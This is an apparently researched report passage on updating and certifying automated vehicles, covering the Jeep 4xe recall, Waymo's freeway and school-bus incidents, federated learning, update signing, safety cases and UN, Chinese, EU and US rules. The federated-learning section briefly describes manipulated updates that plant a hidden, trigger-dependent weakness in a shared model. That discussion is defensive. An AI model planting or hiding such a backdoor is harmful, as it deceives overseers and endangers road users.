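*24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue* reports that owners described suddenly losing power while driving after an over-the-air update on 10 October 2025. The computer that handles the car's mobile connection no longer communicated fully with the one that controls the hybrid drive, which could then restart on the road. By 14 October, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. The manufacturer knew of no crashes. It prevented further power losses with a change on its servers while it worked on a final repair.

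A small first release would probably have revealed this fault. Two hundred complaints from 24,238 cars is about 0.8%. If the manufacturer had sent the update to 1% of the cars and waited four days, it could have expected two complaints from 242 owners, with about a 13% chance of none. Records from the cars could have shown the fault sooner.

### The freeway fix that didn't hold

Waymo's problems with closed freeway lanes show how hard it can be to tell whether an update has worked. NHTSA lists 13 entries into construction zones in spring 2026: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Waymo began sending out improved software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It also changed how it identifies planned closures.

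Further incidents, covered by the next recall, began three months after the whole fleet had received the fix. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. A Waymo car also briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around police who were slowing freeway traffic.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that the incursions had continued despite the corrective steps taken after May. The order covered only California, and Waymo itself extended the pause to its other markets, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) overstates the order's reach. Waymo had offered freeway driving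 in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. As of 30 November, it had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways.

The number of events fell from 13 in 38 days to 11 in 40, while the fleet grew by about 16%. Without figures for freeway mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate whether the number of events per freeway mile fell. The events also came in groups, and the 13 spring events happened on only three days. One badly marked closure can catch every car that passes, so the spring events are closer to three independent failures than to 13, and a week without such a closure provides little evidence about the software.

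For this defect, the team should count different closures rather than kilometres. The team would need about 300 varied closures without an entry to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1% of closures. The California restriction stays until Waymo shows that its corrective action works, and until then the evidence has to come from simulation, closed courses, other states or drives with a person at the wheel.

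NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school-bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed its fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the fix failed to correct the original defect, because incidents can have other causes. In Austin on 12 January 2026, for example, a remote assistant had given the car a wrong answer. The NTSB is still investigating that incident and similar ones.

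Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to report the event. Better evidence would be the number of times Waymo's cars pass a stopped school bus per 1,000 encounters.

### Withdrawing a version

The car should keep its previous software in a separate part of its memory so that it can switch back while parked, even without a connection. However, the old version lacks the new one's improvements and may not work with newer maps. Switching back also doesn't help if the old version has the same defect, as with the flooded roads.

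Restricting where the cars drive is often faster than fixing their software. After the flood incident on 20 April, Waymo applied its new limits to all affected cars the same day, according to NHTSA. The school-bus fix took 18 days after the decision to reach every car. A team should therefore prepare restrictions in advance, such as a command that removes freeways or school streets from every car's permitted area, and test that cars already on those roads leave them safely.

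### Mixed versions and outdated calibration

During a gradual release, cars running different software versions share the road for days or weeks. Waymo's final software release for avoiding gates and chains took seven weeks to reach the whole fleet. The last collision in Waymo's recall report happened on 11 December 2024, during the rollout, and the report doesn't give the car's software version. Every incident record needs the software, model and map versions, and update rules in many countries require similar records.

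Comparisons between versions can mislead if the new one goes first to a city with wide, quiet streets, where any version would have fewer incidents. The team should therefore choose the trial cars at random within each city. It should also limit the number of versions in use. If cars, roadside cameras, edge servers and maps each have two versions, there are 16 combinations, and a fault may appear in only one of them. The Jeep's problem was similar in that it arose between two computers rather than inside one.

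A new model can also make old thresholds wrong. Suppose a runtime monitor raises an alarm when the model's confidence falls below 0.6, and with the old model it raised a false alarm on one frame in 10,000. If the new model gives slightly lower scores and the false alarm rate rises to one frame in 2,000, a car that checks ten frames a second goes from 3.6 false alarms an hour to 18. Higher scores may be more dangerous, because the monitor then raises fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement even if the model makes just as many errors.

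The team therefore has to check after each retraining how closely the scores match the share of detections that are correct. It can collect 400 independent detections with a score near 0.8 and count the correct ones. If the scores are accurate, about 80% should be correct, give or take 4 percentage points. Vehicles that receive a roadside camera's object list also need a notification when the camera's model changes, because they may use its scores to weight each object.

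### Training without collecting the recordings

Federated learning trains a shared model without gathering everyone's recordings in one place. Each device trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changed weights. For a model with 8 million 32-bit weights, this is 32 MB per round. A server then combines the results, usually with federated averaging:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K)/(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

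Here w_k is a weight after training on device k, and n_k is the number of examples on that device. If three cars have 600, 300 and 100 examples and arrive at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for one weight, the shared value is 0.36. The server sends the new model back and the next round begins.

Averaging works less well when devices have very different data. Suppose two groups of cars have the same number of examples, and their errors depend on one weight, w, as w² and 9(w − 1)². The first group does best with w = 0 and the second with w = 1. If each trains to its own best value, the average is 0.5 and the total error is 2.5. The best compromise is w = 0.9, where the total error is 0.9. Averaging after every small training step gets closer to this value but requires far more communication. Larger groups also dominate the average, so a model trained mostly on cars in Phoenix may still perform poorly in snow.

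A lack of labels may be the bigger obstacle to federated learning for perception, because nobody in the car marks the cyclists that its detector missed. Federated learning is better suited to predicting how other road users will move, because the car can record what they did a few seconds later and use that as the label. An operator that owns its cars can upload the clips it needs, so federated learning seems more useful for privately owned cars or for cameras that belong to different cities.

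Federated learning protects privacy less than it appears to. Sen and Dasgupta describe how researchers reconstructed training images from the model updates that devices share. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by letting the server see only the combined update, but the server then can't check individual updates for harmful ones. A manipulated update can make the shared model worse overall, or create a hidden weakness that appears only with certain inputs.

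Some defences limit how far unusual contributions can move the average. But the server doesn't have access to the underlying data, so it can't easily distinguish an attacker's contribution from that of the only car that drove in snow, and a strict filter may discard both. The combined model should go through the same comparison, shadow mode and trial release as any other model. A model with a hidden weakness can pass all three if the trigger never occurs during testing, so the team also needs to control which devices may take part.

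### Fifteen years of upkeep

A car or signal cabinet may stay in use for 15 years, much longer than manufacturers support many of the chips and software inside it. If a city replaces its roadside units evenly over 15 years but each gets updates for seven years, more than half of the units are unsupported at any time. Sen and Dasgupta warn that devices can go unpatched for long periods and accumulate weaknesses that attackers can use.

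The purchase contract should therefore include an end-of-support date, and the unit's certificate should expire on that date unless somebody renews it. Once the certificate expires, cars will ignore the unit's messages and rely on their own sensors, but the city can still use the camera for traffic counts on a separate network. A newer model may also not fit on old hardware, and if the model stays unchanged, more vehicles and road layouts that were not in its training data will gradually appear.

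Updates need digital signatures. The operator signs each file with a secret key, and the device installs it only if it can verify the signature with a public key stored on board. This stops altered files, but not a faulty update that the operator has signed. Anyone who gains control of the signing system can send malicious software to the whole fleet, so the secret key should be on a separate machine and each release should need approval from at least two people.

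Devices should also refuse old versions with known security weaknesses, but this rule can block an emergency return to the previous model. One solution is to package the old model with current security software and sign it as a new release. The team should practise this procedure before an emergency occurs.

A 33-day trial is too slow for a weakness that attackers are already using. The team can shorten it by keeping security patches separate from changes to the driving model. If a patch leaves the model unchanged, the car should produce the same outputs as before on recorded scenes, and the team can check this in hours instead of weeks. Even such a patch should go to a small group of cars first because, as the Jeep update shows, a change to the communications computer could cut the drive power.

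The signature method may need replacing during those 15 years. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures commonly used today, and the newer US post-quantum standards are designed to resist such an attack.

A team can prepare early for the change by listing every place where the car and the roadside units use cryptography, including start-up checks, updates, server logins and radio messages. It should also find out which of these it can change remotely. Some chips store the key for the start-up check in memory that nobody can rewrite, so changing it means replacing the hardware.

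Radio messages may be the hardest to convert to the newer US signature standards. A signature under one of these, ML-DSA, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. If 50 vehicles each signed ten messages a second with ML-DSA, the signatures alone would need almost 10 Mbit/s, while ITS-G5 radios usually transmit at 6 Mbit/s. Adding 2,420 bytes to a 32 MB model update makes no practical difference, so the team can start with model updates.

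## Making the safety case and meeting the law

An update that has passed its trial release still changes the system that the team tested, so the team has to track which evidence remains valid. It records this in the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians". Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

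### A safety case for the example car

The top claim could read as follows:

*On mapped city streets, at up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or in rain without standing water, and with or without 5G, the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and fewer than one trip in 100,000 ends with the car blocking a street for more than ten minutes.*

The conditions limit what the team has to prove, since a claim that included snow would need evidence from driving in snow. The claim also covers blocked streets because a car that avoids crashes can still delay an ambulance. Six sub-claims support the top claim.

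| Part | Sub-claim | Main evidence | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It finds pedestrians and cyclists in time in all permitted conditions | Recorded encounters, split by road user, distance and weather; shadow mode; trial release | A kind of road user missing from the recordings |
| Device | It delivers each answer before its deadline, and faults rarely cause a dangerous one | Heat tests at full load, crowded scenes, fault injection | Dust on the heat sink after two years |
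| Link | The car needs no remote input to avoid a collision | Closed-course drives with the modem off and with bursts of lost messages | A planner that drives faster when no warning arrives |
| Shared data | It only makes the car more cautious, and rarely without reason | Replays with and without the data | Several senders repeating one camera's error |
| Fallback | The car can reach an acceptable stopping place from anywhere on its route | Simulated failures every ten metres | New roadworks that the map doesn't show |
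| Fleet | No single cause blocks many streets for long | A list of shared dependencies, emergency exercises | An expired certificate |

A fleet with 400,000 rides a week could have almost four long blockages a week and stay within the limit. Those blockages could also happen at the same time without exceeding the limit, so the safety case needs a separate sub-claim for the fleet.

Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which the team has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This is useful because people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass and tend to look for evidence that it does. One of the paper's authors works at Wayve, which develops self-driving software.

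Defeaters often reveal a gap between the evidence and the claim. For example, a heat test in a clean chamber shows that a new computer meets its deadline, but the sub-claim covers the computer's whole life. The argument therefore needs a limit on dust and maintenance scheduled to keep dust below that limit.

### When each party relies on another

In this invented example, the carmaker, the network operator and the city each control part of the junction, but their assumptions about one another don't match what each has promised.

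| Assumption | Actual promise |
|---|---|
| The carmaker assumes that warnings cross the network within 100 ms | The operator promises 99.9% availability, averaged over a month |
| The carmaker assumes that a dirty camera stops reporting a clear area | The city promises to clean the camera twice a year |
| The city assumes that cars never rely on its camera | The carmaker has promised nothing |
| The city assumes that the mast keeps working in a power cut | The operator promises to restore service as soon as it can |

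A network operator that promises 99.9% availability can lose the link for 43 minutes a month without breaking that promise, and those minutes could all fall in one rush hour. The promise also doesn't limit delay.

Suppose mud covers the camera and it keeps reporting that the area is clear. The car then passes the parked lorry too fast to stop for a pedestrian who steps out. None of the organisations has broken a promise, and each one's safety case may look sound to a reader who accepts its assumptions.

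Written assumptions and guarantees make such gaps visible before anyone gets hurt. The city's entry for the camera might contain four parts:

- **Assumptions:** The camera has power, its clock is accurate to 10 ms, and its last successful aim check is less than ten minutes old.
- **Guarantee:** In dry daylight, it reports at least 99% of cyclists within 40 metres, and each report leaves the camera within 200 ms.
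- **Response:** If an assumption fails, the camera stops sending clear-area messages within one second.
- **Changes:** The city tells carmakers 30 days before it installs a new model or moves the camera.

The carmaker can now compare this with what the car needs. If warnings must arrive within 300 ms, the network has 100 ms left to deliver them, and the operator's monthly average doesn't guarantee that. A 99% detection rate is useful for extra warnings but far too low to justify driving faster. The response time matters too, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in the second before the messages stop.

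The clause about changes addresses a problem that Lee and colleagues describe for AI in general. An organisation may depend on a model that another company updates without notice, so the version in its safety case is no longer the version in use. A city that rents its detection software is in this position.

Machines can also check some of these conditions while they operate. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) review such contracts for platoons, in which automated vehicles closely follow a leader. Under a conditional safety certificate, a vehicle's guarantee applies only while stated conditions hold. The weakness is that each condition is either met or not, so a guarantee that requires 100 metres of visibility applies in full at 101 metres and not at all at 99.

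Arshadizadeh and colleagues instead use a Bayesian network, which combines uncertain evidence into probabilities, to choose among six states, from normal driving to an emergency fallback. However, their check for unfamiliar images still gives the network a yes-or-no result. They tested the system only in simulation and did not focus on its speed. The method also covers vehicles in one platoon, whereas the junction requires agreements between organisations with different customers and budgets.

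The most reliable remedy is to depend on fewer promises. If shared data can only make the example car more cautious, the car's basic safety doesn't depend on the camera achieving its promised 99%. The carmaker still needs to limit false warnings, and someone must be able to move a stopped car.

### What the standards require

A team can take the structure of its safety case from an existing standard or method. The table gives the main requirement of each of five widely used ones. AMLAS, from the University of York, has a narrower purpose than the others.

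| Standard or method | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Find hazards that electrical and electronic faults can cause, and keep their risk acceptably low throughout the vehicle's life |
| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as performance gaps |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for AI in road vehicles, check the training and test data, and monitor the AI in use |
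| UL 4600 | Write a safety case for the whole autonomous product, covering a long list of topics, and have it independently assessed |
| AMLAS | Build the safety argument for a learned component in stages, from its requirements and data to its deployment |

Chen and colleagues also describe ISO/TS 5083, which combines several of these standards for automated driving. They note that AMLAS focuses on development, requires a lot of manual work and doesn't fully cover systems that keep learning while in use.

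ISO 26262 and UL 4600 help less with the network. ISO 26262 requires a carmaker and its suppliers to divide their safety work in a written agreement, but a mobile operator that sells an ordinary data plan isn't a supplier in that sense, and neither is a city. UL 4600 covers more of the system, but a developer can't use it to make a mobile operator share its outage records.

None of the five sets a maximum number of cars in a fleet that may stop at once or a minimum number of remote assistants. The team has to choose and defend these limits itself, ideally after agreeing on them with the emergency services.

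### What 270 million miles can show

The first half of the top claim compares the car with human drivers, which could be tested by counting crashes per mile. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles this takes. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the year they used. As for a trial release, the required distance is 3 divided by this rate, 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives this far without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

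A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even a car five times safer than human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, which would make it fail the original test. The US average also includes country roads and motorways, so a city taxi service needs a comparison with drivers on similar streets.

In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but theirs concerns deaths, which are so rare that human drivers would average only about three in 270 million miles. Injury crashes are far more common, so the same distance gives a much more precise result.

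Suppose, to illustrate the precision, that comparable drivers had three injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles, they would have 810 injury crashes and Waymo's cars would have 146. Chance alone could move the 146 up or down by about 24, so the reduction would be between 79% and 85%. An error in choosing comparable drivers, or in estimating how many of their crashes go unreported, could matter more than chance.

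The analysis is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's service, as it operated on those roads, was involved in far fewer injury crashes than ordinary driving would have been. It doesn't establish the same reduction in deaths. This kind of analysis also can't justify the first release of a new system, because an operator collects most of the miles it requires after release.

Fleet-wide stoppages, which have happened in San Francisco and Wuhan, need different evidence. A car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything doesn't count as an injury crash. Adding cars to a fleet adds miles, but it doesn't add independent tests of the cloud service they share. Five years without a fleet-wide stoppage would show only that such events happen less than 0.6 times a year, whether the fleet had 100 cars or 10,000.

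A long record can also hide a bad update. At two million miles a week, the fleet drives 12 million miles in six weeks on one software version and, at the assumed crash rates, would have between six and seven injury crashes. If a new version doubled this to 13, the reduction over the full 270 million miles would fall only from 82% to 81%. The safety case should give each version's results separately and rely on the earlier record only where the team can show that the relevant behaviour hasn't changed.

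### Estimates for each situation

An average over all conditions can hide a weakness in the same way. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. If a detector has found r people and missed s in a situation, the usual settings give

estimated detection rate = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

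With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. Each observation reduces the uncertainty. If the car detects rain with only 80% confidence, the method adds 0.8 of the observation to the rain estimate and 0.2 to the dry-weather estimate.

Herd and colleagues applied this to a standard detector, YOLOv12, on public driving images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
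|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The overall figure is accurate for clear days but very inaccurate for foggy mornings, because foggy cases make up less than 0.1% of the data. If they made up 10% of a car's encounters and the rest were like clear days, the expected detection rate would be 0.61.

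The paper treats the foggy result mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict driving in fog. If the 22 people were independent cases, the true detection rate would lie between about 8% and 45%, which is stronger evidence than the paper's reading suggests. However, they may come from only a few images, which would widen the range. Either way, a team shouldn't permit driving in such fog on this evidence.

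Misclassified results can also easily distort the estimate for a small group. When the researchers wrongly assigned some clear-day results to foggy mornings, even a small share made performance in fog look noticeably better. A car that can't reliably detect fog will therefore tend to overestimate its own performance in fog.

CUBICS assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and never gives old data less weight, which matters when a connected fleet replaces its model. If an old model found 950 of 1,000 people and its replacement finds only 70 of the first 100, the combined estimate of the detection rate is still 0.93. The team should start a new count for each model, perhaps with a cautious allowance for the old results.

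The number of situations also grows quickly with each added condition. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, and showing a miss rate below 0.1% in every one would take about 177 million encounters without a miss. The team therefore has to merge situations it has good reason to consider similar. Herd and colleagues also tested only single components. They propose using one component's guarantee as another's assumption, which would be needed for the camera and the car, but leave this for future work.

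### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China. The other, Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

Neither the global technical regulation nor Regulation No. 185 takes effect immediately everywhere. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country has to take the global regulation through its own national process. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest adoption date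 is the end of January 2027.

According to UN News (2026), the global rules for automated driving systems require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life. Manufacturers must also use test environments, including simulators, that meet credibility criteria, submit a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release. The draft's benchmark is at least the level of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes that the rules don't cover systems that only assist a driver.

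It is harder to test a car against this benchmark than to compare it with ordinary traffic, as Waymo did. Ordinary traffic includes drunk and tired drivers, so a car could have fewer crashes than average and still make mistakes that a careful driver wouldn't, such as passing a stopped school bus.

Regulation No. 185 is vague about remote help for automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, counts 19 references to remote functions in the regulation but only one definition, for remote termination. A later proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing. Both terms describe support for a vehicle that keeps driving itself.

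Another GlobalAutoRegs entry describes a compromise to give manufacturers no guidance on how to report cases in which a vehicle needed remote interaction. Senator Markey's office couldn't obtain the number of such cases from American companies.

The rules also leave open where a car may stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance describes the expected end state as fully stopped with the parking brake on, and notes that the requirements don't specify how the car gets there. A car standing in a fast lane could meet that description, but the manufacturer would still have to show that stopping there creates no unreasonable risk.

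Seven parties, including the EU, China and the United States, have proposed a second phase of work. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, it would include at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### China's mandatory standard

China's GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person has to take over on request, and Level 4, where the vehicle reaches a safe state by itself within its design domain. It excludes automated parking. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, which its author made with the help of language models, says the system has to perform at least as well as a qualified and attentive driver, a benchmark similar to the UN's. Authorities review the manufacturer's safety management and safety file, and confirm the results through track, road and simulator tests.

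TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. After Wuhan, operators need to know whether a car that loses its cloud link must leave a fast lane before it stops. The team should require this of its own cars either way.

Separate Chinese standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates took effect in January 2026 and have applied to newly submitted vehicle types since July. Some cities add their own rules for operating fleets. Shanghai requires companies that test or demonstrate driverless vehicles to send staff to a stranded vehicle within 15 minutes. It normally requires one remote safety officer per vehicle, but with approval one officer may supervise up to three.

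A ratio of one officer for every three vehicles would require 1,000 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, compared with about 70 at Waymo. The roles differ because Waymo's assistants only advise, but 119 assistants were enough in the queue model of the San Francisco blackout, so a fixed ratio can be very expensive on an ordinary day. A requirement to handle a specified emergency within a set time would address the risk more directly.

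### European rules for cars, cameras and signals

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: service within a predefined area, trips on a fixed route and automated valet parking. The example car would fall under the first use. National governments still decide how such vehicles may operate on their roads.

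The 2022 text defines critical scenarios to include connectivity problems, and it requires manufacturers to describe functions outside the vehicle, such as a cloud service or roadside equipment. A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle stands still, but may not drive it. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask the vehicle to move itself to a better place at no more than 6 km/h, if it can do so safely. At that speed, the vehicle would take half a minute to move 50 metres, which could be far enough to let a fire engine through.

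The Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Crash comparisons like Waymo's fit this definition better than the UN's careful-driver standard does.

Other laws apply to the remaining parts of the junction.

| Law | Date | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155, cybersecurity | In force since January 2021 | How the carmaker finds and handles cyber risks, including those from suppliers | Roadside units and edge servers |
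| UN Regulation No. 156, software updates | In force since January 2021 | How the carmaker delivers updates safely and records versions | Whether a new model sees cyclists better |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Originally 2 August 2026; 2 December 2027 under the Digital Omnibus, an amending package | AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic | Most direct duties for type-approved vehicles |
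| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | The security of connected products, such as roadside cameras | Vehicles under EU type approval, and how well a camera detects people |

The AI Act may cover the learned signal controller. It defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property, and a controller that can shorten pedestrian greens might qualify. Failure is less likely to endanger anyone if the software only advises engineers, or if fixed minimum times and a conflict monitor limit what the controller can do. If the Act applies, the supplier needs risk management, suitable data, records of operation and human oversight. A city should settle whether the Act applies before it buys the system, because adding records and controls later is harder.

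The Cyber Resilience Act helps with old roadside equipment by requiring manufacturers to provide security updates for a support period that reflects the product's expected use, normally at least five years. They must also give an early warning of an actively exploited weakness within 24 hours. But a fully patched camera can still point in the wrong direction, so the city needs its own guarantee that cameras are aimed correctly and detect what they should.

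### The United States and California

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government doesn't approve a driving system before sale. NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls after sale. The federal safety standards mainly concern physical equipment, such as brakes, lights and seat belts. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, including automated vehicles. Such a review can lead to the removal of a requirement that makes no sense without a driver, but it doesn't test how a model behaves at a junction.

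NHTSA has also asked to continue its incident reporting for automated and driver-assistance systems for another three years, with lighter requirements. Because these reports cover crashes, they would not include most cases of cars blocking streets or show how often cars request remote help.

California regulates operation more closely. Since July 2026, a company has had to answer calls from emergency crews on a dedicated line within 30 seconds. State law also lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The separate penalty for obstruction begins only after half an hour, so a company could answer every call on time and still leave a car in front of a fire station for 25 minutes without incurring it. The example's ten-minute limit is stricter, but the team may need a shorter one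 near hospitals and fire stations.

### Fixed tests or the maker's safety case

The main dispute about these laws is how an authority should decide whether a system is safe enough. It can set tests with fixed pass marks or examine the manufacturer's own safety case. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also contrasts this approach with explicit performance metrics.

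Supporters of safety cases have a good statistical argument. A system that passes 50 track tests, like one that handles any 50 cases without error, could still have a failure rate of 6%. Developers can also tune a system to tests they know in advance, and a test list will miss problems that nobody has thought of. A safety case can cover the whole design domain and different technologies. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a co-author of the paper by Chen and colleagues, welcomed the technology-neutral rules.

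Supporters of fixed tests can reply that the manufacturer writes the safety case and chooses most of its evidence. An assessor needs a lot of expertise to notice what is missing, and two authorities could reach different decisions on the same document. Such differences matter especially under the 1958 agreement, because a lenient approval in one country can carry over to others. A fixed test gives every company the same task, and the public can understand the result.

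Regulators combine tests with a review of the manufacturer's safety evidence. The EU's 2022 rules supplement tests with the manufacturer's documents. China's representative told the UN working group that China's national rules would add more detailed provisions to the UN draft. The version of those national rules described in IGARR's *China* (2026) paired an assessment of the safety case with conformity tests. A draft revision of China's traffic law would also require a qualified institution to test whether an automated vehicle obeys traffic rules.

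Whether an authority should run its own track tests or examine the manufacturer's evidence depends on the kind of failure. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 will pass almost any track test, so the authority has to examine the manufacturer's statistical evidence. But a rule such as "stop where you are when the cloud link fails" produces the same bad result nearly every time, so an inspector could reveal it in a few minutes by cutting the link while the car is in a fast lane.

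Fixed tests therefore suit many of the network failures in the example car's safety case. The authority could cut the link at places the manufacturer doesn't know in advance, delay a remote answer or send the car a false warning. It could then repeat the lost-link test with 20 cars at once and measure how long they block the road.
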